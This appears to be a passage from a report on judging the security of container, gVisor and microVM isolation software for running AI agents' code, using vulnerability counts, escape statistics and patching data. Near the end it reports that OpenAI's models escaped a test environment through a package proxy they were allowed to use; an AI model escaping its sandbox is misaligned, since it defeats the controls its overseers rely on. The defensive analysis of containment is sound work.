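Most kernel CVEs never lead to a known attack, so a count of working exploits is better evidence of the risk to containers. Google's kernelCTF programme, which grew out of an earlier one called kCTF, pays researchers who can take control of one of its Linux test machines from a restricted account. In June 2023 Google reported that researchers had submitted 42 working Linux exploits to kCTF, and that 60% of them used io_uring, a feature added in 2019 to speed up reading and writing.

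Forty-two exploits are few compared with thousands of CVEs, but they show that a skilled researcher with a good reason can regularly break out through the kernel. The count is a minimum, since finders could sell or keep their exploits instead of submitting them. The prizes may also have drawn more researchers to io_uring after a few had won money by exploiting it.

A filter that blocked io_uring would have stopped about 25 of the 42 exploits, because they needed it to work. Some of the researchers would presumably have found another route, but they would have had to do the work again. Google turned io_uring off on its production servers and in ChromeOS, and stopped Android apps from reaching it. A plain count of kernel CVEs wouldn't have identified io_uring so clearly.

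Attackers also seem to be getting faster. Kroah-Hartman's *LLMs and the kernel security process* gives an average time to exploit of 63 days in 2018, five days in 2024 and minus seven in 2026. A negative figure means exploits typically appeared before the flaw became public. These averages can include only exploited flaws, and the slide doesn't limit them to Linux, so they can't show what share of kernel CVEs are dangerous.

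### What a short record reflects

runc's record is short mainly because it's a small program with one job. It also has a huge number of users, and a flaw in it can be valuable, so researchers have good reasons to search it. For runc's own code, a quiet year is therefore moderately good evidence. It isn't evidence about containers in general, because most of the code that keeps them apart belongs to Linux.

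gVisor's short record is harder to interpret. It has a substantial amount of code, but its developers wrote it in a language that prevents most memory errors, which should mean fewer serious flaws. It also has far fewer users than ordinary containers, so fewer outsiders have probably examined it closely. And if its developers assigned a CVE for every crash that a program could trigger, as Linux's do, the list would presumably be much longer. Nobody can tell from the record how much each of these contributes.

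The case for gVisor rests on its design instead. Even if it has many undiscovered flaws, an attacker who finds one will usually still need another to reach the host. Wasmtime has a similar advantage when an operator supplies few functions to the programs inside it, but supplying functions for files, networks and devices gives a hostile program more code to attack. Two companies running the same version of Wasmtime, with the same record, could therefore face very different risks.

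## Choosing isolation software for AI infrastructure

AI companies run large amounts of code that nobody has reviewed. Some of it comes from customers, and a growing share comes from AI agents, in which a language model writes and runs commands, then uses the results to decide what to do next. The companies have to choose software to isolate this code, and a product's vulnerability record is one of the few things an outsider can easily look up.

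### What AI companies isolate and what they use

According to *From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a talk by an engineer on OpenAI's agent infrastructure, an escape in research could put the company's machines and model weights at risk. Model weights are the numbers learned in training, which a thief would need to run the model. In products, an escape could put the machines and users' data at risk.

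Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a different choice for each of three products. The claude.ai chat service runs Claude's code in gVisor on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, which works on a programmer's own computer, uses sandboxing tools for macOS and Linux. Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge whether a command is safe, so it runs code in a full virtual machine.

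Bhardwaj recommends that new companies start with microVMs. OpenAI uses them, according to The Stack, but when the blogger pncnmnp examined ChatGPT's code container in 2026, its startup messages came from gVisor, so OpenAI may use both. Tencent trains agents in gVisor and has scaled these sandboxes to the millions, according to an account published by gVisor (2026). Vercel runs agents' code in Firecracker microVMs, Docker offers microVMs for coding agents, and Modal uses both gVisor and virtual machines.

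Bhardwaj argues for microVMs based on their design, while Anthropic comes closer to citing a track record. Anthropic says that gVisor and Linux's system-call filter have faced well-resourced attackers for far longer than AI agents have existed, so it focused its review on the newer parts it had built itself. This reasoning relies on how hard people have searched for flaws, which is more informative than how many they found.

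### What two or five escapes can prove

Suppose a buyer compares two hypervisors, A and B, over the same five years. People searched both equally hard and found two escapes in A and five in B.

If the true rates are the same, each of the seven escapes was as likely to be in A as in B, like the toss of a coin. There are 128 possible ways to divide them. In one of these A has no escapes, in seven it has one, and in 21 it has two. The probability that A has two or fewer is therefore:

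(1 + 7 + 21) / 128 = 29/128 ≈ 0.23

So A would look at least this much better almost one time in four, even if the products were equally secure. A buyer who had no prior reason to expect A to be better should double that probability to 0.45, because B could just as easily have come out ahead. The data are consistent with B's true rate being anywhere from 0.4 to 26 times A's (a 95% confidence interval). At these rates, it would take 15 years to record three times as many escapes, 6 for A and 15 for B, which would lower the one-sided probability to 0.04.

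Unequal scrutiny can explain the whole difference in vulnerability counts. If people searched B for flaws two and a half times as much as A, we would expect counts like two for A and five for B even if the products were equally secure.

A record with no escapes is also weak evidence. If escapes become public at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in five years is e^(−5λ), which falls to 5% when λ = ln(20)/5, or about 0.6. Five years with no public escapes therefore rule out rates above about 0.6 a year at 95% confidence, but they are consistent with an average of one escape every 20 months. The table gives upper limits for other counts, and the 95% confidence applies to each limit separately.

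| Escapes in five years | Lowest plausible rate per year | Highest plausible rate per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 2.10 |

Even the ranges for zero and five escapes overlap. A supplier would need 30 years without an escape to show that its product's rate was below one in ten years.

These calculations assume that the rate stays constant, that one discovery doesn't lead to another, and that people search both products equally well. A new search method can break all three assumptions by raising the rate in unchanged code, producing a batch of related finds, and working better on one product than on the other.

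Firecracker went five years without a CVE, which implies an upper limit of 0.6 a year. Even at that rate, the chance of two or more in the next four months was less than 2%, but two appeared, one of them found by AI. A single surprising case proves little, because anyone who looks through many products will find one, but better searching for vulnerabilities would produce surprises like this.

 

If a new method finds flaws ten times as fast, the limit from five clean years rises from 0.6 a year to 6.

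### How much of the host an attacker can reach

The size of the interface between untrusted code and the host is easier to measure than the number of hidden flaws. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) ran the same short data-analysis script 100 times in each of five AI sandbox products. They recorded which host system calls the isolation software used and which its filter would have allowed, and counted the software's CVEs from May 2024 to May 2026. Cloud Hypervisor and libkrun, like Firecracker, run microVMs.

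| Isolation software | CVEs in two years | Possible escapes among them | Kinds of host call used | Kinds of host call allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| runc | 4 | 4 | 62 | No filter |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | 41 | 84 |
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | 13 | 55 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | 8 | Filter on 32 of 33 threads, size unknown |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 | 25 | No filter |

The last column matters most, because an attacker who takes over the software can make any call the filter allows, including ones the software never normally uses. The figures for runc are worse than an ordinary container's would be, because the product tested, Daytona, runs containers in a privileged mode that turns off Docker's usual filter.

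Andronchik and Lokhmakov call libkrun's security unmeasured. They leave it out of their ranking because they found no public fuzzing or academic study of it. Ranking the five tools by fewest CVEs would put libkrun first.

A small interface doesn't guarantee few escapes. Firecracker has the tightest filter of those that could be read, yet both of its CVEs could have affected the host. The best evidence that filters help is still the io_uring result from Google's exploit reward program.

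Andronchik and Lokhmakov also checked whether code in each sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that attackers had used before. gVisor exposed the fewest, five. Arrakis, which uses Cloud Hypervisor, exposed 12, one more than the container. This count is a poor measure of the danger to the host, because in a microVM the guest's own kernel handles many of these features. The list also comes from past attacks, so it has some of the same bias as a vulnerability record.

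### New code and memory-safe languages

The evidence on code change is mixed. Android's memory flaws became rarer as its old code aged, and three of Firecracker's five flaws affected only recent versions. But Ozment and Schechter found no significant link between the amount of new code in an OpenBSD release and its number of flaws.

Anthropic's experience supports distrusting new code. The company reports that the hypervisors, gVisor and the system-call filter in its products have been dependable, while a network proxy it wrote itself failed. Docker's agent sandboxes had a similar problem, since the product was new even though virtual machines are an old technology. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) describes a flaw, fixed in version 0.42.0, that let code in a guest read and change files on the host. These are only two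 cases, but they give a buyer a reason to ask which parts of a product are new and whether an operator can turn them off.

A programming language can offer more specific protection by preventing memory errors. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the Memory Safety Problem, Once and for All*, cites reports from Microsoft, Google and others that these errors cause 60–70% of their vulnerabilities. A language that prevented every memory error would still leave the other 30–40%.

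All five programs in the table use Rust or Go, which prevent most memory errors, so this criterion doesn't distinguish between them. It does distinguish them from Xen, QEMU and Linux, which are mostly C. Even so, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor each had a serious memory error in those two years. The three runc flaws from November 2025 came from mistakes in handling files, which neither language prevents.

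At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Microsoft's David Weston recommended memory-safe languages and formal proof because AI had made attacks cheap. The next day, Yan Shoshitaishvili described attempts to rewrite important C and C++ libraries in Rust. Forrester (2026) reports that the bugs did not disappear, but it gives no counts and doesn't identify the kinds of bug that survived. If the surviving bugs were mostly logic errors, the rewrites may still have removed the most dangerous flaws.

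Google used AI to rewrite giflib, an image library, in Rust. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new version was as fast as the old one but that AI translations still needed human oversight. Differential fuzzing gives both versions the same inputs and compares the results. It's a good way to catch translation errors, but it can miss logic errors copied from the old version.

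Rust's standard library has memory errors too. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several that Microsoft researchers found with an AI system. Some could affect programs written entirely in safe Rust, because the library relies on unsafe code internally.

Comparing CVE counts between languages is also misleading, because a Rust product can collect CVEs for problems that wouldn't count in a C product. *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++* (Kobzol, 2026) explains that Rust programmers generally consider a library faulty if ordinary code could use it to corrupt memory, even if no known program does, while C programmers more often blame the program that misused the library.

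### What a proof covers

Formal proof offers stronger evidence than any record, because it covers inputs that nobody has tried. The best-known example is seL4, a very small kernel that can also support virtual machines. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C did what their specification required. They had found 16 defects by testing and found another 144 while working on the proof, so a record based on the tests alone would have left out 90% of the 160 known defects.

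The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that later projects could reuse. It assumed that the hardware worked correctly and, at first, that the compiler and a few hundred lines of assembly code did too. It doesn't cover device drivers or the software that imitates hardware for a virtual machine. seL4 can confine a faulty driver, but an AI company would still need a large amount of unproved code to run ordinary Linux programs on GPUs.

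Most buyers therefore need to know which parts of a product have a proof and what each proof establishes. A proof that one guest can't write to another's memory is valuable even if the network card's code has no proof, but it doesn't protect against an operator who connects the guest to the wrong network.

### How quickly fixes reach the machines

A supplier's speed in releasing fixes matters less because operators often take much longer to install them than suppliers take to release them. Sistany cites Verizon figures on flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Organisations fully fixed 26% of these in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

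Andronchik and Lokhmakov found the same gap in AI sandboxes. The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor released every fix in the two-year period on the day the flaw was disclosed. But Arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days, during which 12 newer versions came out, so it lacked fixes for two serious flaws, including one that might allow an escape. Daytona's containers isolated code less strongly but had all of the runc fixes.

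A buyer can check whether a product is up to date with patches by comparing the version it installs with the supplier's latest release. Fast patching doesn't help against a flaw that only an attacker knows about, but it's one of the few selection criteria that an operator can improve without changing products.

AI-written patches won't necessarily fix a flaw. In 1Password research described by Forrester, only 26% of such patches removed the flaw without changing the program's intended behavior. More than half left the flaw exploitable, added a new one, or both.

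### GPUs and hardware faults

AI workloads often need GPUs, which add privileged software that doesn't appear in the vulnerability record of a hypervisor or container runtime.

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit gives containers access to its GPUs, and part of it runs with the host's privileges while a container starts. In September 2024 NVIDIA fixed a flaw, found by the security firm Wiz, that could let a hostile container take control of the host. The fix was incomplete, and NVIDIA issued another CVE and a second fix in February 2025. In July 2025 it fixed a different escape, which Wiz had demonstrated at that year's Pwn2Own contest. None of these three CVEs belongs to runc or Linux, so an operator who runs containers on NVIDIA GPUs would add them to runc's four possible escapes in the table, for a total of seven.

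The GPU driver is another risk, and the isolation design affects how much damage a driver flaw can do. Containers on one machine share the host's driver. gVisor checks GPU requests but passes many of them on to that same driver, so its developers tell operators to keep the driver up to date. A virtual machine can have its own whole GPU, with the driver inside the guest, so a driver flaw normally gives an attacker control of the guest only. The operator must still prevent the GPU from accessing the host's memory and clear the GPU's data before the next customer uses it.

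Giving each guest a whole GPU is expensive. In his talk, Bhardwaj described a limit of one sandbox per GPU. According to the write-up published with the talk, this limit applies when a guest gets the whole device, but some GPUs can be divided between virtual machines if the hardware and the supplier's driver allow it. Dividing a GPU puts more of NVIDIA's software on the host. In January 2025 NVIDIA fixed a flaw in this software that could let a hostile guest corrupt memory, and a hypervisor's own vulnerability record would not include that flaw.

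Hardware can also fail in ways that no software record covers. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that repeatedly accessing an NVIDIA A6000 GPU's memory could change nearby bits. A single changed bit could reduce an AI model's accuracy from about 80% to less than 1%. Turning on the GPU's error correction prevented the attack but reduced speed and available memory. The same year, researchers at ETH Zurich showed that a guest could exploit a processor's predictions about upcoming instructions to read secrets from QEMU on the host. The protection had to be added to Linux because there was no mistake in QEMU's code to fix.

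### When two layers fail together

Operators often put one barrier inside another. If an attacker must break both, the chance of success is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has)

If each of two layers has a 10% chance of failing in a year and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. That chance is higher if one flaw can break both. In the table below, each layer's total chance of failing stays at 10%, and failures not caused by a shared flaw are independent.

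| Chance of a shared flaw that breaks both layers | Chance that both layers fail |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1% |
| 2% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 10% |

A small chance that both layers share a flaw removes most of the benefit of adding the second. If that chance is 5%, the second layer only halves the risk instead of reducing it tenfold.

The shared part is often the host's kernel. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a flaw in Linux's networking code that let a guest in a Firecracker microVM read the host's memory. A researcher working with an AI model demonstrated this on Vercel's live service, but took full control of a host only on his own test machines. Firecracker's record doesn't include the flaw because it was in Linux. A few months earlier, Andronchik and Lokhmakov had written that a host kernel flaw would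 allow an escape from a microVM only if the microVM software had a flaw too.

A new method of finding vulnerabilities can make isolation layers fail together even if they share no code. Suppose each layer has a 5% chance of failing in nine years out of ten, but a new method raises that to 50% for each layer in the tenth. Each layer's average is 9.5%, and multiplying the averages gives a 0.9% chance that both fail. The true average is 2.7%, because both layers are more likely to fail in the same year. Using different suppliers and programming languages reduces this problem but can't remove it if the same AI model can search both products.

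Prompt patching helps reduce the time when two isolation layers are vulnerable at once. If each layer has a known, unfixed flaw for 43 days in a year, at unrelated times, the expected overlap is about five days. If the operator installs each fix within five days, the expected overlap falls to less than two hours.

Some escape routes bypass every layer of isolation. When OpenAI's models got out of a test environment in July 2026, the weak point was a package proxy the company had let them use, not the sandbox. Vercel now argues that a microVM is only half of the barrier and network controls are the other half. A second sandbox around the first wouldn't protect an operator whose network rules allow a way out of both.

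### A container, gVisor or a microVM

A hypothetical company runs Python code written by AI agents for thousands of customers. The customers share servers, the code doesn't need a GPU, and the company can install fixes within a few days. It's choosing between gVisor, Firecracker microVMs, and ordinary containers started by runc.

The design of ordinary containers is enough to rule them out, because one kernel flaw that code in a container can reach may expose every customer on the server. The company could use containers if each customer had a separate machine, but it would then be relying on the separate machines to isolate customers.

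runc's record adds little to this. It had four possible escapes in two years and gVisor had none. If their true rates and exposure were equal, the chance of all four being in runc would be 1/16, or about 0.06. Three of the four came from similar mistakes and appeared together, so it's fairer to count them as one event. The comparison is then two against none, with a probability of 1/4.

Choosing between gVisor and Firecracker is harder. Firecracker's filter allows fewer host system calls than gVisor's, and each customer gets a separate Linux kernel, so more programs run unchanged. gVisor has continuous public fuzzing, while Andronchik and Lokhmakov found none for Firecracker, though AWS may well fuzz it privately. gVisor can also run on servers that don't support virtual machines.

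The record appears to favour gVisor, which has had no possible escapes, while Firecracker has had two. Suppose the company starts out thinking it equally likely that the products have the same escape rate or that Firecracker's is three times as high. The chance that both escapes would be in Firecracker is 1/4 in the first case and 9/16 in the second. The second chance is 2.25 times the first, so the company's probability for the higher rate rises from 50% to 69%.

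Even this conclusion gives the counts too much weight. The counts may differ because people searched Firecracker harder. gVisor's developers also usually release a fix long before they publish the CVE. Its four most recent CVEs appeared between 165 and 458 days after the fix, so some of its flaws from these two years may still be missing from the count. One of Firecracker's two flaws was in a component that is off by default, and the other was in its second line of defence. If the company doesn't use that component and counts only flaws that could start an escape, both counts are zero and the odds return to even.

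Firecracker is a reasonable choice for this company because its customers' agents will try to install and run ordinary Linux software. The company should leave optional components off, keep the host's kernel up to date and restrict what each microVM can reach over the network. gVisor would be equally reasonable if the company's servers couldn't run virtual machines, or if most of the code were simple enough to work in gVisor. If the code needed GPUs, the company would first have to compare how each design shares the driver.

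The individual vulnerability entries are more useful to the company than the totals. Firecracker's entries show which component to leave off and that the jailer needs patching as promptly as the rest of Firecracker. The runc entries show that customers shouldn't control container setup. The company could act on these lessons without knowing which product has more flaws left.
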